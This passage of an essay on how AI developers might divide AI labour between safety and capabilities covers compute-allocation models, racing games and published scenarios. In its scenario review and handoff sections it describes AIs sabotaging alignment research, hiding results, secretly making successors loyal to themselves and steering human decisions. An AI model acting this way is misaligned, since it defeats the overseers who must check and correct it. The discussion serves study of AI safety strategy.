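| Productivity of late labour (g) | Chance of catastrophe with late use | Better choice if early knowledge lasts | Better choice if half of it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
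| 0.8 | 61% | Early | Early |
| 1 | 58% | Early | Late |
| 1.5 | 51% | Early | Late |
| 2 | 45% | Late | Late |
| 3 | 38% | Late | Late |

If early knowledge lasts, the two choices are equally good when

g = 1 + log₂[H₂ / (H₂ − H₁)],

which is about 1.6 here. If half of it is lost, the break-even falls to about 0.9.

Growth in compute alone could be enough to reach 1.6. If compute doubles every six months, the same share provides 2.8 times as many chips nine months later. If four times as much labour makes research only twice as fast, those chips produce 1.7 times as much progress, even if the AI researchers don't improve. The answer also depends on when the danger comes. If the two halves were equally dangerous, late labour could never do better than early labour, because even removing all the danger of the second half would only halve the total.

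### Starting high and cutting back

The example leaves out other uses of the compute. In Gan's model of the takeoff period, extra safety compute is taken from customers, who lose about nine times as much from giving up a percentage point of compute at the end of takeoff as at the start. By the end there are eight times as many chips, and better models make each chip's services ten times as good, though diminishing returns limit how much customers gain from these increases.

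Gan proves that if safety research does not become more productive, the best plan keeps lowering safety's compute relative to customers' compute. The result holds while the developer is free to adjust both shares. The ratio rises only if

growth rate of σ > λ/A + G/2 − r + (μ/2) × dF/dt.

- σ is the safety knowledge gained per month at a 5 percent safety share.
- λ/A is the current hazard divided by all the hazard still to come. New knowledge loses value as the danger it could have reduced passes.
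- G is the growth rate of compute and r is the discount rate on customers' services. Together, G/2 − r is about 5.5 percent a month.
- μ × dF/dt is the growth rate of the quality of customers' services.

The best twelve-step rule that Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and lowers the share at each step. The share reaches 5 percent halfway through the capability range, at about month 15. Under this rule, the chance of catastrophe is 51 percent, compared with 57.7 percent under a constant safety share of 14.8 percent that takes the same amount of service away from customers. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the chances of catastrophe are about 14 and 16 percent.

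A rule with a single change does nearly as well. It gives safety 25.8 percent of compute until about month 12 and 5 percent afterwards, and the chance of catastrophe is 52.1 percent. So "early" here means before the dangerous last few months, and much of the work can still happen in the second half of the takeoff period. Safety researchers also don't end up with far fewer chips when their share falls, because compute grows eightfold, and 5 percent of it at the end is about as many chips as a third of it at the start.

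This result depends heavily on Gan's baseline assumptions that neither better AI nor growth in total compute speeds up safety research. If better AI sped it up but compute growth did not, then with the hazards of the full-speed path, σ would have to rise about 16-fold over the takeoff period before the ratio rose at any point. If learning from dedicated compute also grew with the square root of the number of chips, σ would have to rise only about 3.4-fold.

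In Gan's model, better AI makes capability research ten times as productive by the end of takeoff. If it did the same for safety research, and learning also grew with the number of chips, the best plan would increase the ratio of safety compute to customer compute for roughly the first year. The case for starting with a high ratio is therefore strong if AI helps little with safety research, but much weaker if it helps safety and capability research equally.

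### Pausing early or late

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a developer should stop capability research for 12 months and give the freed compute to safety. After the pause, capability research follows its original course a year late. The table shows how the best starting date changes if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if early findings stop applying to later models.

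| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | With the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only in the bottom row, where it lowers the risk by just three points. Pausing too early therefore adds little risk in this model.

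Pausing too late can be worse than not pausing. The cumulative hazard saved by a short pause, per month, is roughly

σ × A − w,

where w is the monthly danger of keeping the current model in use. For a pause at the start in which safety keeps its 5 percent share, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It becomes negative at month 15.9, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little later danger left to reduce.

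A limit on monthly danger can still force a developer to wait. Under the assumptions of the bottom row and a limit of 0.15 a month, the developer stays within the limit only if it starts its pause between months 13.5 and 15.8. Too little of the knowledge from an earlier pause would still apply to the last models, and a developer that waited longer would exceed the limit before pausing.

### The case for slowing down late

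The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown is most valuable late in takeoff, when going too quickly is more dangerous and the AIs available during the extra time are better at alignment research and at helping people govern AI. The group therefore objects to holding capability research to a constant share of compute, because most of the extra time would come while AI is still relatively weak.

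Gan's equations support the point about timing. If a developer cuts capability research from 50 to 12.5 percent of its compute for the whole takeoff, takeoff lasts 26.6 months instead of 18, but 7.9 of the 8.6 extra months come in the lower half of the capability range. The upper half, where most of the danger lies, lengthens only from 2.9 to 3.6 months, because the developer has many more chips by then.

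Those 7.9 months come at a good time if safety researchers can learn as much from weak models as from strong ones, because little can go wrong while models are weak. If the researchers need strong models, the months come too early.

A rule that allows only older models to do AI research slows progress more at high capability levels. Gan compared such a rule with fixed compute shares under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. The older-models rule's effect ranged from raising the chance of catastrophe by 12 points to lowering it by 36, while fixed shares always lowered it, by 15 to 71 points. Delaying late helped when safety research improved with better models or more compute, or when danger continued after takeoff. These conditions are quite plausible, so the comparison doesn't refute the AI Futures Project's view, but it does make a late slowdown look like the riskier option.

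### Are these the same decision?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different decisions. Gan's twelve-step rule concerns when to move compute from customers to safety, and leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. The AI Futures Project discusses when to slow capability research. A developer could do both by giving safety a large share from the beginning and slowing capability research near the end.

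But they differ on when to slow down. When Gan triples the amount of service customers can give up, the best twelve-step rule also cuts capability research, but mostly at the start, and restores it to 50 percent of compute by about month nine. Slowing down early gives safety researchers more time before every later model, and the developer spends the extra months with models that are not yet very dangerous.

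The disagreement stems partly from what the developer does with a dangerous model during a late pause. Gan assumes the model stays in use. The AI Futures Project would want the developer to withdraw a model caught misbehaving until good protections are in place. If withdrawal removed the danger of waiting, w would be zero and a late pause would always help, as long as researchers learned something. But the developer would also lose its best AI researcher, and having better AI researchers was part of the reason to wait. It could perhaps keep using the model under very tight restrictions, which would be less safe than withdrawing it and slower than using it freely.

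In Gan's model, the risk of each step also does not depend on how fast the developer takes it, which makes an early delay look good even if the developer later catches up quickly. If developers who rush are more likely to miss warning signs, the late steps are the ones to slow down.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that waiting also carries a practical risk. A government that plans to slow AI development later might change its mind, or might not agree that the Automated Coder has arrived until AI has passed more dangerous milestones. The group is confident that aggressive slowing should begin around when the Automated Coder arrives, but its members disagree about whether to start sooner. Slowing early could reduce the US lead over China, or protect it if American companies used the time to make their models harder to steal.

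Spending safety labour early seems the better default, especially on work that should carry over to later models, such as monitoring and computer security. A developer should still keep some labour in reserve for problems that only strong models will reveal. There is a stronger case for slowing capability research late than for saving safety labour until then, because a late slowdown gives people time to respond to what they have just found.

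### Handoff as a deadline

Some safety work has to be finished well before takeoff ends, because people may hand further safety work over to AIs. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a full version of this handoff, in which AIs do virtually all the work of developing aligned successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. For this to go well, the AIs must not be scheming and must be aligned and capable enough to do these jobs. People need good evidence of this before the handoff, because afterwards they would rely on the same AIs to tell them whether it was a mistake.

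Redwood Research thinks it is safest to hand safety research and strategy over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate that work. A far more capable AI might do better research, but it would also be harder to control if it turned out to be misaligned. This risk limits how long a developer can wait for more capable AIs to do the work.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use "handoff" for a broader process that is already under way. Their report for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, divides handoff into three parts: doing the research, reviewing it and making the decisions. These decisions include what to investigate and whether to start an expensive training run, release a model or weaken the oversight of AI agents. Handoff is complete when AI agents develop their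 own successors without humans directing, carrying out, reviewing or authorising any of the work.

By this definition, handoff is well advanced in some respects. Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01 percent of what AI agents do inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Decision-making is the least advanced part, since people still set broad research directions and approve the most important steps.

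Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies expect to complete handoff in 2027 or 2028. If so, handoff could come around the start of the takeoff period, since Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder is mid-2028. But a company could keep people in charge of major decisions even after it has an AI capable of running its research.

Competition makes this harder. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80 percent of the time in its work sessions waiting for human input, so removing a human check can save a lot of time. A company might therefore complete handoff through many small changes, without deciding that its AIs were ready.

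An early handoff leaves much less labour for the safety work that must come before it. In the earlier example of an 18-month takeoff with a constant 5 percent safety share and no software progress, safety receives 303,000 copy-months of AI labour. If the handoff comes at month 12, only 130,000 copy-months (43 percent) are available before it. To get all 303,000 by then, the developer would have to give safety about 12 percent of its AI labour from the start.

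The deadline can also pass while people still formally approve every decision. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and the people using them chose it 86 percent of the time. Their report suggests that companies list the decisions they will not delegate, then plant flawed proposals to see how often people reject them. If people approve most of the flawed proposals, AI is already making those decisions in practice.

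A mistake at handoff could be very hard to correct. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned agent influences the training of its successor and sabotages the tests that would reveal the problem. Each new generation would be more capable but no better aligned. So tests for scheming and methods for checking AI research should come early, even if later AIs could do the same work ten times as fast. Fixing security flaws in power grids can more reasonably wait for more capable AIs, if attackers do not get such AIs first.

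## Why competing developers may give safety too little

Competition may lead a developer to do less safety research than it knows it needs. If its AI escapes control, everyone suffers, but the developer may weigh only its own losses when it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. The first developer to reach highly capable AI may also gain a large advantage, such as most of the market, and compute used for safety research can't help it get there sooner.

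Safety research also helps rivals. If a developer publishes a better way to detect scheming, its competitors can use the method without paying for the research. A developer that would slow down if the others did can't easily tell whether they have, because companies make much of their progress before they release anything.

### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each gives either 5 or 25 percent of its compute to safety. Each developer that gives 5 percent adds 20 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and each that gives 25 percent adds 5 points. If both give the same share, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If not, the one that gives less to safety has a 75 percent chance of winning. If there is a catastrophe, both get nothing.

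| | B gives safety 25% | B gives safety 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A gives safety 25% | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 19, B gets 56 |
| A gives safety 5% | A gets 56, B gets 19 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If both developers give safety 25 percent of their research labour, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and each expects 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45. If only A cuts its share, its payoff rises to 0.75 × 0.75 × 100, or about 56. If B has already cut, A gets 30 if it also cuts and about 19 if it stays at 25 percent. Each developer therefore does better with the lower share whatever the other does. Both cut, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent and leaves each expecting 30, although both would prefer the outcome in which they stay at 25 percent.

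The developers cut safety here because doing so improves their chance of winning the prize. If each had an even chance regardless of its safety share, cutting that share would lower A's payoff from 45 to 37.5, and neither developer would do it.

Shared harm can lead developers to give safety too little even without a contest, as long as a lower safety share brings some private gain. Suppose developers A and B will each get half of a prize worth 100 if they survive, and cutting its safety share makes a developer's half worth 30 percent more because it arrives earlier. If only A cuts, the chance of survival falls from 90 to 75 percent. This lowers A's expected payoff by a sixth, but the 30 percent gain more than makes up for it. B also loses a sixth and gains nothing. If both cut, the chance of survival falls to 60 percent, and each expects 39 instead of 45.

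Developers also have a reason to hold back on safety research because each gets only part of the benefit. Suppose two developers have 5 percent shares, and a research project would lower the risk from each by five points if both used the results, which is worth 5 to each of them. If the project costs 7, neither will do it alone, even though their combined gain would be 10. Once a developer has the findings, it has good reason to give them away, because it would also suffer from a catastrophe caused by its rival. The main problem is therefore likely to be too little research rather than unwillingness to share it, unless rivals use the findings to go faster.

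These results depend on how much the developers fear a catastrophe. In the original example, both would give safety 25 percent if each stood to lose more than 75 on top of the prize. Some catastrophes would kill the companies' leaders, who may care far more about that than about market share. They could still choose the lower safety share if they thought it added little to the risk.

### Three developers in a race

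*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the model of the takeoff period to three competing developers. Each developer gives a fixed 5 percent of its compute to safety and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them stood to gain.

Gan models how fast developers go, and sets the safety share instead of letting them choose it. Developers in the model earn nothing from serving customers, so if they could choose, they would move the compute that serves customers to safety. The results therefore bear on the safety share only indirectly, through developers' reluctance to take compute from capability research.

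A developer accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by enough to make up for arriving later. Gan calls the required reduction the hurdle:

hurdle = N × [r + κπ(N − 1)/N]

- N is the number of developers, here 3.
- r is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month.
- κ is the advantage of a head start, set at 0.075 a month. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, instead of one in three.
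- π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, here half.

The term in brackets is a developer's private gain from arriving a month sooner, which is 0.25 percent from discounting plus 2.5 percent from better odds of winning. This gain is multiplied by N, here three, because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The result is about 8.3 percent, so a racing developer slows down by a month only if that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083.

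Gan compares this with a rule that gives all three developers the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint profit. One of them wins the prize whatever the share, so the contest no longer rewards speed, and the share is set with all the hazard taken into account. The hurdle falls to 0.25 percent. The table also shows what happens when only one of the two causes is removed.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Capability research's share of all compute | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
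|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A lottery awards the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, or 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Making developers count all the hazard they create then lowers it by only six more points. If that change comes first instead, it lowers the chance by 42 points, and removing the contest lowers it by another 27, or 39 percent of the gap.

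The share of the gap attributed to each cause depends on the order in which the two are considered, because their effects multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard will give up a private gain from speed, including better odds of winning, only if doing so reduces the hazard three times as much as a developer that counts all of it would require. With either cause alone, capability research would get at most a few percent of compute. On average over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 44 percent, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

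These percentages are weaker evidence about real companies than they seem, because nobody measured the strength of the contest. Gan assumed that racing developers give capability research half their compute, then chose the κ that produces that split. Whatever discounting and shared hazard can't explain therefore counts as the effect of the prize. Real developers might hurry for other reasons, most obviously because they think the danger is small. In the model, if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and shared hazard alone push capability research above half of compute. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophic risk are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't for a full-speed takeoff, but a developer that treated them as the risk at full speed would give capability research more than half its compute even with no prize.

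### A larger safety share during a race

If every developer gives safety 25 percent of its compute and the race continues, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. In the one-developer version of the model, the same safety share lowers the chance to 46 percent if capability research stays at half of compute. The risk is higher in the race because developers respond to the lower danger by raising capability research to 75 percent of compute, which leaves none for customers.

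Under a common rule, the chance falls to 4.1 percent with a 25 percent safety share, compared with 5.8 percent with a 5 percent share. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from going slower.

I would not rely much on the size of that difference, however.

Giving capability research 0.06 percent of compute nearly stops it, and takeoff ends after 69 months only because total compute grows about 2,900-fold in that time. Developers might struggle to pay for that growth without better models to sell. If the common rule may delay takeoff by at most 12 months, the best rule gives capability research 7.7 percent of compute and leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, which is not much better than the 53.6 percent in a race where safety gets a quarter of all compute.

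### One developer slows down alone

Suppose one of Gan's three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of compute while the other two choose their own shares. The other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the one the common rule achieves.

Most of this comes from the restrained developer's own models. If its rivals hadn't reacted, the chance would still have fallen to about 61 percent. But because of its restraint, the developer finishes takeoff about four years after the others, so its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to roughly 1 percent.

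Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, they find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

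Gan's result differs more in size than in direction. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and by speeding up if the prize is comparatively small. The model's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these two cases. A commitment also has to be believable, and rivals who remember OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge might reasonably doubt the next such pledge.

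### What makes a race more dangerous

Developers usually give safety a smaller share of their resources when they have more competitors. In Gan's model, two developers give capability research 11 percent of their compute, three give it 50 percent and four give it 95 percent, the most they can. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

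They also find that above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though they expect to lose from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). Suppose winning safely is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm, and whoever wins has a 40 percent chance of causing one. The expected value of winning is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. If two firms race and are equally likely to win, each expects −50. A firm that quits while its rival continues expects −80, because it faces the same danger with no chance of winning. Both would be better off if neither raced, but either would do worse by quitting alone. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while building it as fast as they can.

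Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when compute gets cheaper, as AI labour should during crunch time. Their developers buy compute and split it between safety and performance. The odds that a developer avoids disaster are proportional to

(safety compute)^α × (performance compute)^(−θβ)

Here α and β measure how well safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster quadruples its compute for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, that chance rises to 59 percent. If θ is 1.5, it falls to 41 percent, even though the developer uses four times as much compute for safety and hasn't changed safety's share of the total.

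Inequality between developers can affect safety. Jensen and colleagues find that a developer with much cheaper compute than its rivals can win and still be safe, but a modest advantage can backfire because the rival cuts corners to keep up. They checked these results numerically for many sets of values but did not prove them in general. People seem to behave similarly in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Companies with boards and safety teams may behave differently from participants in a simple game, but a developer that has just lost its lead probably won't devote a large share of its research labour to safety.

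### What developers know about each other

Seeing each other's progress could make developers safer or less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) concludes that more information usually makes a race more dangerous. In its model, each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and it then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level.

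How far teams cut safety depends on their enmity, which runs from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses

safety = μ / (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1,

where μ is the highest possible skill. The table uses their formulas with μ set to 2, so that skill can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution.

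| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that secrecy can lead competing firms to give safety too little. In their model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the best model gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, firms that start level can keep pace with safety, and racing regardless of the danger is no longer stable. In between, both outcomes are stable,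 so the result depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint can last because each firm knows that if it starts racing, the other will too.

A rival's threat to race in response is a weaker deterrent if firms can hide their progress. Suppose firms that keep pace with safety work move at half their top speed. A firm that secretly races for six months then gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of danger, firms therefore hold back only if rivals can see new models soon enough.

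The two models' conclusions differ because Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut precautions, while Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to what they learn. Developers will make many decisions during crunch time, so the second model seems more realistic, though the first may describe the final weeks better. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety advances by itself, without using either firm's resources. Their model can therefore explain why firms might slow down, but not who would fund the safety research.

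### Will companies treat AI labour differently?

In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, a 2025 essay, Michael Dickens points out that AI companies assign only a small minority of their human researchers to alignment. If it will make sense to put most human-level AIs on alignment, it should already make sense to put most human researchers on it. Since companies don't do that, Dickens expects them to give alignment a similarly small share of their AI labour.

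Companies could answer that they have to stay competitive for now and will change course when their models become dangerous. Dickens replies that the second-placed company will be at most a few months behind at that point too, so the leader will have the same excuse. A company that intended to put safety first later could prove it by doing so today. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, estimates that companies invest roughly 100 times as much in capabilities as in alignment, and adds that they often retract their voluntary commitments. Anthropic's figure of 6 percent for one week implies a less extreme ratio of about 16 to 1 for its research compute, but safety's share is still small.

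The argument is good evidence about what companies will do by default, but AI labour is easier to reassign than human labour. A capability researcher may need years to become a good alignment researcher, while a company can switch a copy of an AI to safety work in seconds. The danger will also be easier to see in the last stage before highly capable AI, but neither difference removes the competitive pressure.

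Competition can encourage developers to fix the failures that customers notice. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe as well as capable. In such a market θ is low or even negative. AI agents may be similar, since a business has little use for one that deletes its files or obeys instructions hidden in an email. But customers may not notice that a model is scheming, and it could still be an excellent product, so developers have much less commercial reason to work on the failures that matter most in crunch time.

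AI labour also makes safety research cheaper. A commenter on Dickens's essay argues that a constant 5 percent might be enough, because the AIs doing alignment research get better as the models they have to align get more capable. Safety research may also gain more from extra labour than capability research does, and a sufficiently general solution might not need constant replacement. This is a strong objection to the view that a small share must be too small, but a weaker reason to expect a larger share, because cheap AI labour makes capability research cheaper too. In Jensen and colleagues' formula, cheaper compute makes developers safer only if it directly improves safety by more than the resulting increase in capability reduces it.

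Staff and governments can also put pressure on developers. Many employees of AI companies have called for slower development, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several companies publicly supported the idea in September 2026. This fits the racing models, since a company that would fall behind by slowing down alone may welcome a rule that binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, makes the same point about companies that call for regulation.

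Employees have influence over a company partly because it needs them. That influence will shrink as AI takes over their work, so they would do better to use it before crunch time. Legal pressure doesn't fade in the same way, but it has been weak so far. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects that audits could lower the risk by improving safety work, but that the race would continue because each developer would still gain as much from getting ahead.

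## How published scenarios divide AI labour

A scenario is a step-by-step story of how AI might develop. Its authors have to specify details that a model can reduce to a single number, such as who works on alignment, which AIs they can use and what happens when a test goes badly. These details are all assumptions, so a scenario in which a safety effort succeeds shows how its authors think success could happen, but not how likely it is.

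*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month and has two endings. Its supplement *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how OpenBrain divides its chips. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project released in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do. Greenblatt offers strategies instead of a story, each assuming a different amount of political will.

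Some of the same people worked on these sources, so agreement between them is weak evidence. AI Futures Project lists six authors for *AI 2040*, including Greenblatt and four people who worked on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean).

In the table, the time for *AI 2027* runs from the month AI takes over coding to the month superintelligence arrives. For *AI 2040* and Greenblatt's Plans A to C, it is the time available for safety work.

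| Scenario or plan | AI labour and safety's part of it | Who decides | Time | Outcome or aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed; alignment gets 3% of internal workloads | A committee of company leaders and officials, by 6 votes to 4 | 9 months | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 400,000 copies at 75 times human speed by February 2028; split not stated | The same committee, by 6 votes to 4 the other way | 13 months | Aligned superintelligence under the committee's control |
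| *AI 2040* | AI does more alignment research as it becomes better aligned | The US and Chinese governments | 10 years | Superintelligence in 2040 |
| Greenblatt, Plan A | Extensive investment in safety | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | A slow, controlled takeoff |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | Focused safety efforts | The US government | 1–3 years | Use of the lead for safety |
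| Greenblatt, Plan C | The leading company spends its lead on misalignment | The company | 2–9 months | A fast handoff to AI |
| Greenblatt, Plan D | A small team with limited compute | The team, with minimal support from the company | Set by the race | Some reduction in risk |

### What alignment gets in the race ending

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 with a model called Agent-3. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. This labour makes algorithmic progress only about 50 times as fast, because the company is short of compute for experiments.

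In the AI 2027 scenario, 200 staff at the fictional company OpenBrain know the full capabilities of its best model at the start of 2027. Ten of them (5 percent) work on alignment and 140 work on capabilities. The safety share rises to 25 percent if it also includes the 25 people in security, monitoring and control and the 15 on teams that prepare for dangerous capabilities.

In Dean's breakdown for the last quarter of 2027, OpenBrain uses 20 percent of its compute for training runs, 13 percent for customers and 4 percent for monitoring. The other 63 percent goes to internal workloads: 22 percent to generating training data, 35 percent to experiments and 6 percent to running AI researchers. Alignment gets 3 percent of the internal compute, or about 1.9 percent of the total.

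In 2024 alignment had 5 percent of OpenBrain's internal workloads, which used only a quarter of its compute, so alignment had about 1.3 percent of the total. Over the scenario, alignment's share of internal work falls while its share of all compute rises. Its compute grows about 90-fold, but an alignment team in this position could still fall further behind.

Dean calls this breakdown a best guess rather than an informed forecast. The figure of 4 percent for monitoring by late 2027 is particularly doubtful, because Dean's stated method would take only about 1 percent of compute. That method is to have a model that needs a tenth as much compute check half of what the AIs read and write. A note in *AI 2027* also uses 1 percent.

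OpenBrain seems to give safety a somewhat smaller share of its research compute than Anthropic did in the week of July 2026 for which Anthropic published a figure. If training runs count as research, OpenBrain gives alignment about 2.3 percent, compared with Anthropic's 6 percent. However, Anthropic's figure covers safety research in general, so the gap for alignment alone may be smaller.

A 3 percent share still provides a great deal of labour. If alignment also gets 3 percent of the AI researchers, it has 9,000 copies in September. At 50 times human speed, they do as much work as 450,000 people, or 37,500 person-years of research each month.

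In AI 2027, OpenBrain can't use much of Agent-3's labour for alignment research. Agent-3 copies can code experiments quickly, but the alignment team can't trust them to tell good solutions from ones that only look good, so the judgement of ten people limits progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues also assume that Agent-3 is worse at alignment research than at capability research, partly because it has had far more training in capability research. Agent-4 deliberately holds back on the small part of alignment research that might solve the alignment problem or expose its own scheming.

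Raising alignment's share of labour from 3 to 40 percent would provide 13 times as much of it without changing the scenario's ending. The additional copies of Agent-4 would produce more research that people could not check, and would still sabotage the part that mattered.

The race ending of AI 2027 includes a large and successful alignment effort, but Agent-4 carries it out for its own benefit. Agent-4 is given the task of designing its successor, Agent-5, and secretly works out how to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. With 300,000 researchers, this takes about a month. The problem is easier for Agent-4 than for people because it can build copies of itself into the new design. Even so, AI 2027 evidently assumes that capable researchers can solve alignment quickly if they all want to.

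### What changes in the slowdown ending

The endings diverge in October 2027, when the safety team presents its evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. DeepCent, a Chinese developer, is two months behind at that point. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain removes the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. The copies now have to message each other in English, which older models can read and search for lies. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, about five times the expertise it had before. The researchers isolate earlier versions of Agent-4 and ask each about its past research. The versions can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other, and the team discovers that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability and hidden the results. OpenBrain shuts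 it down.

Next, the company builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 makes AI research only 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is also still misaligned, but it can't plot without the team noticing. The researchers can therefore try one training method after another, read how each resulting model thinks and keep what works. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Its successors reach superintelligence in April.

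The scenario does not say how OpenBrain divides its AI labour during these months. The closest it comes is a list of techniques that OpenBrain might use, which includes spending more of the compute budget on alignment training, "e.g. 40% instead of 1%". These percentages refer to training a model to have the right goals, which is different from research into how to do so.

Hundreds of alignment researchers also join OpenBrain's project. The president uses emergency powers to shut down the projects of OpenBrain's leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising the company's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. With two and a half times as many chips, a company can greatly expand safety research without taking anything from capabilities.

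The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. The key step, from Safer-1 to Safer-2, takes about two months. If alignment research also went 20 times as fast as usual, those two months would equal a little over three years of ordinary progress.

People survive in this ending mainly because the team discovers a training method that gives a model the intended goals. The team can tell that the method works because the model's reasoning is readable. If Agent-4 had stayed in charge, extra months would have given it longer to prepare its successor, and Agent-4 would have done any extra labour itself. The four months are useful because OpenBrain first stops relying on Agent-4, which it cannot trust, and then learns how to build a trustworthy AI.

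Both endings rest on an assumption about whether the AIs' reasoning can be read. OpenBrain gives up readable reasoning in March 2027, when it lets its models think in long strings of numbers that carry far more information than words. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that the first AIs to automate research might instead reason mostly in honest English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the story more hopeful. They also consider it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4, in which case the committee would not have had the evidence it voted on.

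The slowdown ending describes what its authors thought would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point, and it isn't a recommendation either. The outcome is still fairly uncomfortable. AIs write most of the safety case for the final model, some of the alignment researchers beg for more time, and a small committee controls superintelligence.

### Spending a lead

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up its lead to do safety work. It spends October training a weaker model, and by December DeepCent has caught up. Greenblatt's plans generalise this tradeoff, so that the amount of safety work depends on how much lead time someone is willing and able to give up.

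The arithmetic is simple if the rival moves at a constant pace. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows its capability research to a fraction f of the rival's pace. The rival catches up after

L / (1 − f) months.

A developer that stops completely uses up a two-month lead in two months. At half the rival's pace, the same lead lasts four.

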